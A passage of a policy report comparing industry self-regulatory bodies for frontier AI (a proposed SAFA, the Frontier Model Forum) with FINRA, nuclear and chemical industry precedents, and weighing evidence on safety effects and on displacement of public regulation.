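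| Model tests | Standards for outside testers; its own tests undecided | The body's staff test models and audit developers |
| Penalties | Not announced | Extra tests, closer monitoring, fines or suspension of a model |
| Appeals | Not announced | To the body's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court |
| Funding | Not announced | A charge on companies that sell computing power |
| Foreign models | Not announced | Must meet US rules, but their developers get no vote |

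SAFA could still voluntarily adopt some features of the supervised version, such as a majority of independent directors, published rules and an appeals panel. But it could not give itself the power to make a rival join or to keep a non-member's model off the market.

### Speed, expertise and independence

Supporters of the FINRA model think an AI regulator built on it could hire skilled staff and act quickly, which a government agency would struggle to do. Thomas estimates that a top AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. CAISI's entire annual budget of $10 million would cover only ten such engineers. An industry-funded body could pay the market rate and update its tests without waiting for a new law.

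SAFA might move even faster, because it would not need anyone's approval for its rules. But Thomas's case for speed depends on a supervisor that can step in. He warns that without outside pressure, a self-regulatory organisation's best strategy is to write one set of rules that meets its legal duties and then stop, and SAFA would have no legal duties to meet.

Industry funding also creates a conflict of interest. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. The problem could be worse for SAFA than for FINRA, which can spread its costs over more than 3,000 firms. If the three founders alone funded SAFA in equal shares, each could remove a third of its budget by leaving.

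Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs that SAFA might combine. Neutral donors would pay for writing the standards, AI companies would fund shared testing tools, and outside institutions would run the tests. Each company would commit both funding and access to its models for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. They add that there is no settled method yet for testing frontier models, so early results from any such body would be provisional.

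Thomas prefers a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all AI developers. The regulator would then depend less on any one developer, but the charge would require a law.

An agency like the FAA, which Amodei prefers, would deal with the conflict more directly. Government inspectors would not depend on developers for their budget, and a developer could not avoid their decisions by withdrawing. But the agency would have trouble paying for experts, and it would be exposed to politics, as CAISI has been. SAFA would be less vulnerable to a change of president, but its founders could still withdraw their support.

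### Developers outside the founding group

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with SAFA's founders, so it has a commercial reason to complain. But his complaint has some basis in the reported plan, under which three companies would choose the first standards and others might have to meet them later.

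Developers of open models have an additional worry because they cannot recall a model after release. They would want to be present when SAFA chose between, for example, requiring developers to shut down a dangerous model within a day and requiring stricter tests before release. Hassabis proposed putting open-source representatives on the board, but there has been no report that SAFA plans to do so.

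Under Thomas's design, companies that deploy open models would answer to the government supervisor but would not take part in the self-regulatory organisation. American businesses could use a foreign open model only if the supervisor had cleared it, and would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. A supervisor could strike down a rule that unfairly favoured the large laboratories, but open developers would still have no vote on the rules.

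Hoefer supports the FINRA model but takes the danger of a cartel seriously. He would start with voluntary participation and keep members from deciding who counts as a frontier developer. If Congress later made participation compulsory, he would have the law expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The body would have to show by then that it had improved security without becoming a cartel.

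### The constitutional objection

Some lawyers object to the FINRA model because it gives government power to private people. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, so an AI version would too. The clause requires the president to appoint anyone with major executive power with the Senate's consent, but Congress can let the president alone appoint officials with less responsibility. FINRA inspects firms, enforces securities law and writes regulations, but none of the people who do this work hold such appointments. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument to the court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

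A related doctrine forbids Congress to give binding power to a private body without enough government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected a broader challenge by the brokerage Alpine Securities, according to the Washington Examiner. These rulings suggest that an AI version could survive if a government agency approved its rules and reviewed its most serious penalties before they took effect. This oversight would reduce the speed that attracts supporters, especially if the agency needed months to review an order against a model already on sale.

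Morgan and Thomas disagree most sharply about presidential control. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore wants a private board whose members no president can dismiss, to protect AI safety decisions from politics. Morgan argues that the FINRA model is unconstitutional because it puts executive power beyond the president's control.

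SAFA would largely avoid this objection because it would have no government power. But if Congress made membership compulsory, as it did for brokers in 1983, SAFA would need a government supervisor and would face the same challenge as FINRA.

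## Do members of these bodies behave more safely?

Plans for a standards authority assume that belonging to a joint body makes a developer more careful. The best evidence would be that companies became safer after joining and improved more than similar companies that stayed out. Suppose an expert scores a developer's safety at 50 out of 100 before it joins and 70 two years later. If a similar developer that never joined rose from 50 to 65 in the same period, membership probably explains about 5 of the 20 points. The other 15 may come from causes that affected both companies, such as new laws, better tools or public pressure.

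No published study of AI companies appears to have this design. The main studies compare members with outsiders, which overstates the Frontier Model Forum's effect because it admits only companies that already have safety programmes. It also requires members to have a model near the front of the field, and companies that can afford one can usually afford a large safety team. In the example, comparing the member's score of 70 with that of an outsider that had always scored 30 would suggest that membership added 40 points. This is a selection effect, a difference that comes from which companies joined and would exist even if joining did nothing.

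A better study would follow companies from before they joined the Forum, but it could include only Amazon and Meta, the two that joined after its founding.

### The White House commitments

The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 offer one way to compare members with nonmembers. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The government did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept the commitments.

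In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws became two indicators: whether a company offered rewards for reporting unsafe behaviour, and whether its existing rewards for finding software bugs covered AI. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

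The companies' average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The table gives separate averages for the Forum's six members and the ten other companies.

| Commitment | Forum members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, in-house and with outsiders | 67% | 17% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 83% | 35% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 44% | 10% |
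| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 100% | 88% |
| Report what models can and cannot do | 81% | 54% |
| Research risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Use AI and education to meet society's needs | 50% | 27% |
| **All 30 indicators** | **74%** | **41%** |

Every Forum member scored higher than every non-member. Part of the gap is circular, because companies could earn a point for information sharing just by belonging to the Forum. But removing the two indicators on sharing information with other companies and belonging to a group that shares warnings would shrink the gap only from about 34 points to 30.

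The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 16 largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for them. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were Forum members by the time of the study, so we cannot use the scores to separate the effect of membership from the effect of whatever made those companies sign early. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, but one company is too few to tell these effects apart.

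All 16 companies also belonged to AISIC, the US government's consortium, and their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Membership was therefore almost useless for predicting how well a company documented its safety work.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, entirely because Palantir's score is 0% in one and 100% in the other. Meta, a Forum member, scored zero. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A low score may only mean that a company published nothing, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. But for each security indicator, at least one company published evidence, so others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

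### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent evidence and relies on expert judgement instead of a checklist. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A (worth 4 points) to F in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

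| Company | In the Forum? | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | No | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | No | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
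| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The four Forum members have an average score of 2.07, compared with 0.64 for the five non-members, but the members' scores vary widely. Meta's score is closer to Z.ai's than to Google DeepMind's, although Meta had belonged to the Forum for two years. Anthropic, which has the highest score, is the only Forum member missing from the Partnership on AI's 2025 list of partners.

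The column on current harms comes closest to measuring results. It covers, among other things, how models perform on safety tests, how companies handle serious incidents, and military use. Meta, a Forum member, does worse in this column than two Chinese companies that are not members. Members lead most clearly in areas that depend more on what a company writes down and publishes, and a company must do both to join the Forum.

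Nationality also complicates the comparison. Three of the outsiders are Chinese and one is French. The institute notes that Chinese developers tend to follow government standards rather than publish their own promises, and it gave the experts a summary of Chinese rules to help them allow for this. Among American developers, there are four members and only one outsider, xAI. Its F is consistent with membership helping, but a company that cared less about safety would also have been less likely to join.

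Changes over time are slightly more informative. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta's grade had risen and OpenAI's had fallen, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's had stayed the same. Three of the four non-members with earlier grades had done worse. That favours the members, but all of them had joined well before winter 2025. The experts linked Meta's more serious attitude to a change in its leadership, and no one has reported that the Forum played a part in that change.

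The Future of Life Institute also found a gap between the Forum's guidance and its members' practice. The Forum considers threat simulations with novices the most realistic kind of test, but according to the institute, no company had run one on the flagship model the institute was grading. The Forum's own biology trial used older models. The leading members do test versions of their models that rarely refuse requests, as the Forum recommends, though they may have started before the Forum recommended it.

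Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relied mainly on what companies disclose, and it could not verify their claims. It also used news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

### Promises that members weakened together

In December 2025 the members' frameworks still set conditions for halting the development or release of a dangerous model. In the version METR reviewed, for example, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger.

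By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. In version 3.0 of its frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what they did. One expert said this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

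A joint body is supposed to prevent this by helping rivals hold back together. The Forum has announced no action against any of the four, and neither it nor the Partnership on AI appears to have criticised them publicly. The Future of Life Institute takes part in the Partnership's European committee, but it published its criticism under its own name.

The Forum may have objected in private, and its members face competition from xAI and Chinese developers, whom it cannot bind. Antitrust law would have made it risky to replace four separate promises with a joint one. The companies might also have loosened their promises further without the Forum. Still, four members loosened the same kind of promise while they belonged to the Forum. This is stronger evidence about its influence than their good grades, which may reflect what the companies were like before they joined.

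### Pollution and accidents in the chemical industry

Researchers can measure the effects of joint bodies better in older industries. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry lost public trust. Its main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt.

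The companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. In principle, a member could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel a member for persistently ignoring the programme, but it expelled no one for this in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's toxic releases from a federal register to which plants must report, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally pollute, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

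Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. This selection effect was the opposite of the Forum's, so comparing only pollution levels would have made the programme look worse than it was. King and Lenox avoided this problem by comparing how quickly companies improved, accounting for their size and initial pollution levels.

The study found no evidence that the programme helped. In the simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for fixed differences between companies. This adjustment comes closer to the ideal comparison, but it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement, rather than that it made members worse.

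The industry's toxic pollution fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies that had not joined. If so, a joint body can make outsiders safer, and a comparison between members and outsiders would miss that benefit.

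The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for differences between companies that join and those that don't, it used regulatory pressure over pollution, which pushed some companies to join but should not have affected accidents directly. It estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

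The results may differ because of who is harmed. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and stops production, so its managers have a strong reason to use good advice, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If AI follows the same pattern, a joint body will do more to prevent theft of its members' models than to prevent those models from helping someone build a weapon.

Outside inspections alone did not solve the problem. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on pollution. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. In *The Promise and Peril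 of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that successful programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The certification results suggest that checks achieve little without such pressure, so an AI standards authority that relies on auditors alone may have little effect.

The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. This protection may be deserved if members were having fewer accidents. But it can also weaken the incentive that led to the body's creation, because a company that is no longer hurt by a rival's accident has less reason to press the rival to be careful.

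### How nuclear operators police one another

A widely admired example of industry self-policing is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling (*Changing Business as Usual*, 2011).

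INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks at each site. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, including some from other companies' plants who joined for a single inspection. They watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and how staff handled problems. INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

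Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

Nuclear companies also face financial pressure. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says the federal Price-Anderson Act in effect makes American plants insure one another, so each company has a financial stake in how well the others run theirs. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

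The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that carries out its own inspections, backs up this system. The Deepwater Horizon commission reports that INPO keeps its grades from the public but notifies the agency if it finds serious problems. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the agency its assessment of a plant by 2000, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks losing its right to operate.

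American reactors have become much safer and more reliable since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but it is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Federal regulation also changed after the accident. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives the power companies most of the credit.

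Few of the conditions that helped INPO exist in AI.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert inspection | INPO inspects every site | No joint body inspects developers; six companies have agreed to hire their own auditors |
| Pressure from peers | Chief executives see one another's grades | The Forum publishes no grades, and most of its directors work on policy |
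| Shared losses | Plants in effect insure one another | No equivalent scheme, though an accident could damage every developer's reputation |
| A regulator in reserve | A federal agency can close a plant | American testing is mostly voluntary, although export controls forced Fable 5 offline in June |
| Limited competition | Regulation reduced rivalry between power companies | Developers compete intensely for customers |
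| Everyone belongs | All existing operators are members | xAI and all Chinese developers are outside the Forum |

The Forum could create some of these conditions itself. A small team of safety engineers from the other members could examine each company's tests and report a grade to all six chief executives. But a visiting AI engineer might learn how a rival trains its best model, whereas a nuclear engineer who visits another company's plant learns little that would help win its customers. Developers would need inspectors who did not work for competitors, or strict limits on what visiting engineers could see.

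*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining INPO. These companies did not live through Three Mile Island and may see the institute as a club for older firms. AI has many more new entrants, so a voluntary AI body would face this problem from the start.

### Benefits that company scores would miss

Defenders of these bodies can accept all of this evidence and still argue that it measures the wrong thing. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that joint bodies can apply developers' expertise and resources to new risks. This might produce faster warnings or better tests, which wouldn't necessarily change a company's published policies. For example, if Google blocked a dangerous jailbreak because Anthropic had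 warned it, neither company's grade would change.

Comparing members with outsiders can make the Forum look less effective than it is. The Forum publishes most of its guidance, so an outsider such as Mistral can use it without joining. If the guidance made both groups equally safer, the gap between them would stay the same and the comparison would show no benefit.

This is a good argument against treating the gap in grades as a measure of the Forum's value. It doesn't show that the benefits exist, and the Forum has not published enough about its private channel for outsiders to tell.

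An outside group could test the claim about faster warnings without seeing confidential material. It could find 20 jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, report each to a single Forum member, and check every day whether the other companies had blocked it. If the other members typically took three days and xAI took thirty, the private channel would probably explain some of the difference, especially if members had been no faster than xAI at fixing jailbreaks reported directly to each company. The testers would need a safe way to handle the prompts and the companies' permission to keep trying them.

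## Do these bodies displace public regulation?

A joint body could make its members safer and still leave the public worse off if legislators relied on it instead of passing a law that would have done more. Critics who make this argument often treat three claims as one: that companies join to avoid regulation, that membership improves their image without changing their conduct, and that public rules are weaker as a result.

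The claim about motive needs evidence of what companies wanted, such as internal documents, participants' accounts, or patterns in company lobbying. Reputational cover is harder to prove because it requires showing both that companies gained trust and that their conduct did not change. Pollsters do not appear to have asked whether people trust a developer more because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Showing that a body displaced regulation requires judging what legislators would have done without it.

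Each claim can be true without the others. A company might join only to prevent a law, improve its testing while it is a member, and see the law pass anyway. Another might join with good intentions and, by setting a good example, persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary.

### Why a modest promise can stop a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models displacement as a game between companies and consumers. The paper is about pollution, but the reasoning also applies to safety. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law, which requires learning about the problem, organising and lobbying. If they campaign, the companies lobby against them and the government settles on a rule.

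Suppose a safety law would be worth 10 to the public, and winning it would cost campaigners 6. Campaigning gains them 4, so they do it. But if the companies voluntarily adopt safeguards worth 5, the law would add only 5, which is less than the campaign costs, so the campaigners don't pursue it. Any voluntary safeguards worth more than 4 would have been enough to prevent the campaign.

If winning the law cost 12, nobody would campaign and the companies would have no reason to offer anything. If it cost only 1, the companies would have to offer more than 9 and might prefer to fight the law. Companies are therefore most likely to prevent a law when campaigning for it is expensive but still worthwhile. In the model, they can do so over a wider range of costs if they act together, which gives them a reason to form a joint body.

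In the example, people get safety worth 5 at no cost instead of safety worth 10 at a cost of 6, so they are less safe but better off by 1. More generally, Maxwell and colleagues find in their model that, under certain conditions, both companies and consumers gain when voluntary action replaces a campaign, once lobbying costs are included. The three economists therefore favour letting companies coordinate such action, despite the usual antitrust concerns.

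That conclusion is less secure for AI, because the model treats voluntary steps as binding, like cleaner equipment built into a factory. AI developers can withdraw a promise, and four Forum members have weakened their promises about pausing. If the companies in the example dropped their safeguards after the campaign ended, the public would have no protection and would face the cost of 6 again. In the model, the people at risk can also lobby, but a pandemic started with an AI's help would kill people in countries with no say over the developer.

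*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later paper, adds an economic model in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A two-year delay matters more for AI than for most products because developers release new models every few months.

Some evidence supports the first half of the theory, that companies act when they fear a law. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after allowing for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. This does not establish that the voluntary cuts prevented any laws, although Maxwell and colleagues cite one case that offers some support for this. The chemical company Union Carbide reportedly used its industry's Responsible Care programme as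 a reason to refuse stricter practices.

### Do voluntary steps reduce support for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used survey experiments on six environmental issues to test whether voluntary action by companies changes support for government regulation. For example, they asked people whether the US government should ban plastic food containers, then asked again after telling them to suppose that companies had voluntarily agreed to use recycled plastic. Either all companies or only half took part in the agreement, and the containers had at least 70% recycled content in the ambitious version and 30% in the modest one.

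The table shows how far support for the strict rule moved on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person considered three issues, and the ranges cover separate estimates for the first, second and third.

| Group | People | All companies, ambitious step | All companies, modest step | Half the companies, either step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a conservation group | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
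| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Government officials | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

The share of companies taking part affected support for regulation much more than how ambitious their steps were. Malhotra and colleagues surveyed 1,708 adults and ran two later experiments with about 2,000 people each, and found that the general public did not distinguish between ambitious and modest steps. In a separate study of 608 officials, support for regulation fell by 7 to 11 points when 95% of companies took part, and by 12 to 16 points when all of them did.

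Malhotra (2019) used simulations to estimate how these shifts could affect a political contest. Supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, in 16% when all companies took a modest step, and in 4% when all took an ambitious one.

The effect on a real debate would probably be smaller, because opponents would attack the voluntary scheme and companies might break their word. The officials are also an unusual group, since only 9% of those invited completed the survey and about three-quarters of those who did worked in local government. The contrast between full and partial participation is less certain too, because most people saw both versions one after the other. When only answers to the first version of the first issue are counted, participation by half the companies lowered support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon supporters and by 4 points among officials.

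If people think about AI in the same way, the Forum is poorly designed to prevent a law, because xAI and every Chinese developer are outside it. A standards authority that eventually covered the whole industry would be a greater threat to public regulation. But a joint body also needs wide membership to stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones.

Exposing a weak scheme may not restore support for a law. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, randomly assigned 2,112 Swiss voters to read either a neutral text about parliamentary procedure or a description of voluntary action by retailers or car importers. Some of the descriptions came with an accusation that the companies were greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental record. The accusation made people think the voluntary action was less effective but only modestly changed their views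 on regulation. Kolcava concludes that petitions and organised campaigns are a more reliable check on companies than shifts in public opinion.

### What the companies feared when they founded these bodies

The most direct evidence of motive comes from the Partnership on AI's beginnings. Weeks before its launch in 2016, The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* reported that people in the industry were planning a "self-policing organization" because they worried about regulators stepping in to create rules. Some of the reporting relied on four anonymous sources involved in the talks. The blog post *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (mathbabe, 2016) objected that the public could not see how these insiders decided what counted as harm, or to whom.

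The New York Times named no bill that the companies wanted to stop. A Stanford study panel had just said that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks vary by field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who funded the Stanford project, was taking part in the industry talks and became one of the Partnership's first co-chairs. The companies therefore seem to have been preparing for a possible threat. This fits the theory, because a campaign is easier to discourage before it starts. But an IBM manager said that government had a role, and one of the Stanford report's writers denied opposing all regulation.

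The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, when Congress was beginning to work on AI legislation and the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI. The day before the launch, Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that the leading AI companies were the same ones that had evaded oversight of social media. In *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, Zakrzewski and Tiku reported consumer advocates' complaint that self-regulatory bodies in general distract policymakers and derail laws. PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’* reported the same criticism of the Forum itself.

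The timing is weak evidence, because the public alarm that makes politicians consider a law also gives sincere companies a reason to cooperate. Sam Altman's statements are similarly ambiguous. He invited Congress to regulate in May 2023, as Confino (2023) noted, but told an audience in Jordan in June that he was asking for rules on a future model as smart as all of humanity, not on existing models. A company could take that position because it sincerely feared such a model or because it wanted to postpone regulation.

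### What members lobbied for on their own

The Forum says it does no lobbying, but its members have lobbied on several important bills. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Its successor, SB 53, relies more on disclosure, and New York's RAISE Act covers similar issues. Companies also took positions on whether Congress should stop states from passing such laws. The table is based on a 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation.

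| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal limits on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns at first, then cautious support | Endorsed it | Not listed | Opposed them, but later said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | No public stance | Not listed | Supported them |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed it | A trade group representing Google opposed it | A trade group with ties to Google opposed it | Called for federal leadership |
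| Meta | Lobbied against it | No public stance | Opposed it through several groups | Supported them |
| xAI (outside the Forum) | Its chief executive supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

OpenAI, Google and Meta had also tried to limit the duties that the EU's AI Act would place on general-purpose models. OpenAI did so in 2023, the year it helped found the Forum. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet those duties, while the other five members of the Forum signed. More recently, MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* named Google DeepMind and Anthropic in a report on companies seeking industry-led safety standards.

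This is good evidence that several members wanted weaker or fewer binding rules while they belonged to a body that promotes safety. It does not show that every member did, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A trade group's opposition is weaker evidence of a company's position than the company's own letter, because the group speaks for many businesses. The institute's summary does not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

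There is also little sign that the companies used the Forum as an argument against regulation. The objections in the summary concern innovation, trade secrets and the burden of following different rules in different states, not Forum membership. OpenAI came closest when it urged California to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" with safety frameworks that the US government and its allies were already developing, but those are official frameworks. The public comments listed by the Frontier Model Forum up to September 2025 were responses to federal agencies on subjects such as testing and misuse, and none concerned the state bills. Direct lobbying by large companies is a simpler explanation for Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 than the existence of a small non-profit.

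SAFA is the strongest evidence that these bodies displace public regulation, because the White House left it to SAFA's three founders to act first on standards. But the private plan came after a public one, the executive order, had stalled. The companies' work could still delay regulation further if officials treat it as a reason not to try again.

Some politicians who dislike regulation also object to private substitutes for it. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) reports that senior US health officials attacked the Coalition for Health AI, a group that promotes responsible AI in medicine. They feared it would become a "cartel" that shut out small companies. The coalition replied that membership was voluntary.

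### When the law adopts voluntary practice

Frontier AI frameworks are the main evidence that these bodies do not displace public regulation. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and California's SB 53 made publishing one a legal duty when it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted the same revenue test in the version of the RAISE Act signed in March 2026, according to Rijo.

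The table compares voluntary practice with the two sets of official rules. Details of the EU code come mainly from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for developers that want to comply.

| Subject | Voluntary practice | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Each company chooses | Catastrophes, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Always includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
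| Capability thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own |
| Outside testers | Each company decides | Companies must describe how they use them | Companies must give them access, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | No public deadline | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Deadline depends on severity |

The rules raised the standard in several ways. The EU's list includes dangers, such as harmful manipulation, that most Forum members' own frameworks left out in December 2025. A developer following METR's document would also repeat its full risk assessment for its most capable models at least every six months.

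California's most important change was to make companies' published commitments enforceable. Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its published framework. That is a small amount for these companies, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies. A developer can still legally weaken its framework, for example by dropping a promise to pause, but it must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

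Both sets of rules largely copied voluntary practice on the hardest question, which is how much danger is too much. METR suggests one possible threshold for cyberattacks, which a model crosses if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. But METR points out that the EU code does not prescribe this level and that developers can choose another. A company that chose 40 hours instead would not add safeguards until its models were much more capable.

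SB 53 also lets joint bodies influence what developers are legally expected to do. A developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, and the Forum is the obvious place for the largest developers to form a consensus. If the Forum leaves "significant" help with a biological weapon undefined, a company can follow the industry's best practice without defining the term either. The EU code's wording is more demanding, because signatories promise a state-of-the-art framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice".

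Voluntary action has not prevented regulation altogether, since the EU and California passed binding rules. Congress did not. The Forum's members were the same companies in all three places, so local politics must explain much of the difference.

Voluntary frameworks may still have made the rules weaker. California rejected SB 1047 and a year later accepted a law built around documents that the leading developers already published. Legislators may have settled for disclosure because the companies had made it look sufficient. Or they may have needed a working example before they could pass anything, in which case the frameworks made regulation happen sooner. Choosing between these explanations would require drafts, letters and interviews showing why legislators dropped particular duties.

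### The argument about ethics washing

Scholars of technology had a version of this dispute before frontier AI frameworks existed, over "ethics washing", the use of ethical principles, advisory boards and similar measures to look responsible while avoiding outside control. By 2019 Microsoft had published AI principles, Salesforce had hired a chief ethics officer, and Google had created an ethics board and dissolved it after heavy criticism. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Both ethics & legislation are needed to address risks associated with AI*, AI Now Institute co-founder Kate Crawford argued that such measures all depended on companies policing themselves, and she wanted external oversight instead.

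The criticism applies most clearly to promises that require nothing of a company. A principle such as "AI should benefit everyone" rules out no product, so nobody can show that a company has broken it. Access Now left the Partnership on AI partly because it wanted outright bans that a body with so many corporate members would never support. The argument fits frontier AI frameworks less well, because they contain specific promises. Four developers weakened their commitments to pause, and critics could show this only because the companies had published them.

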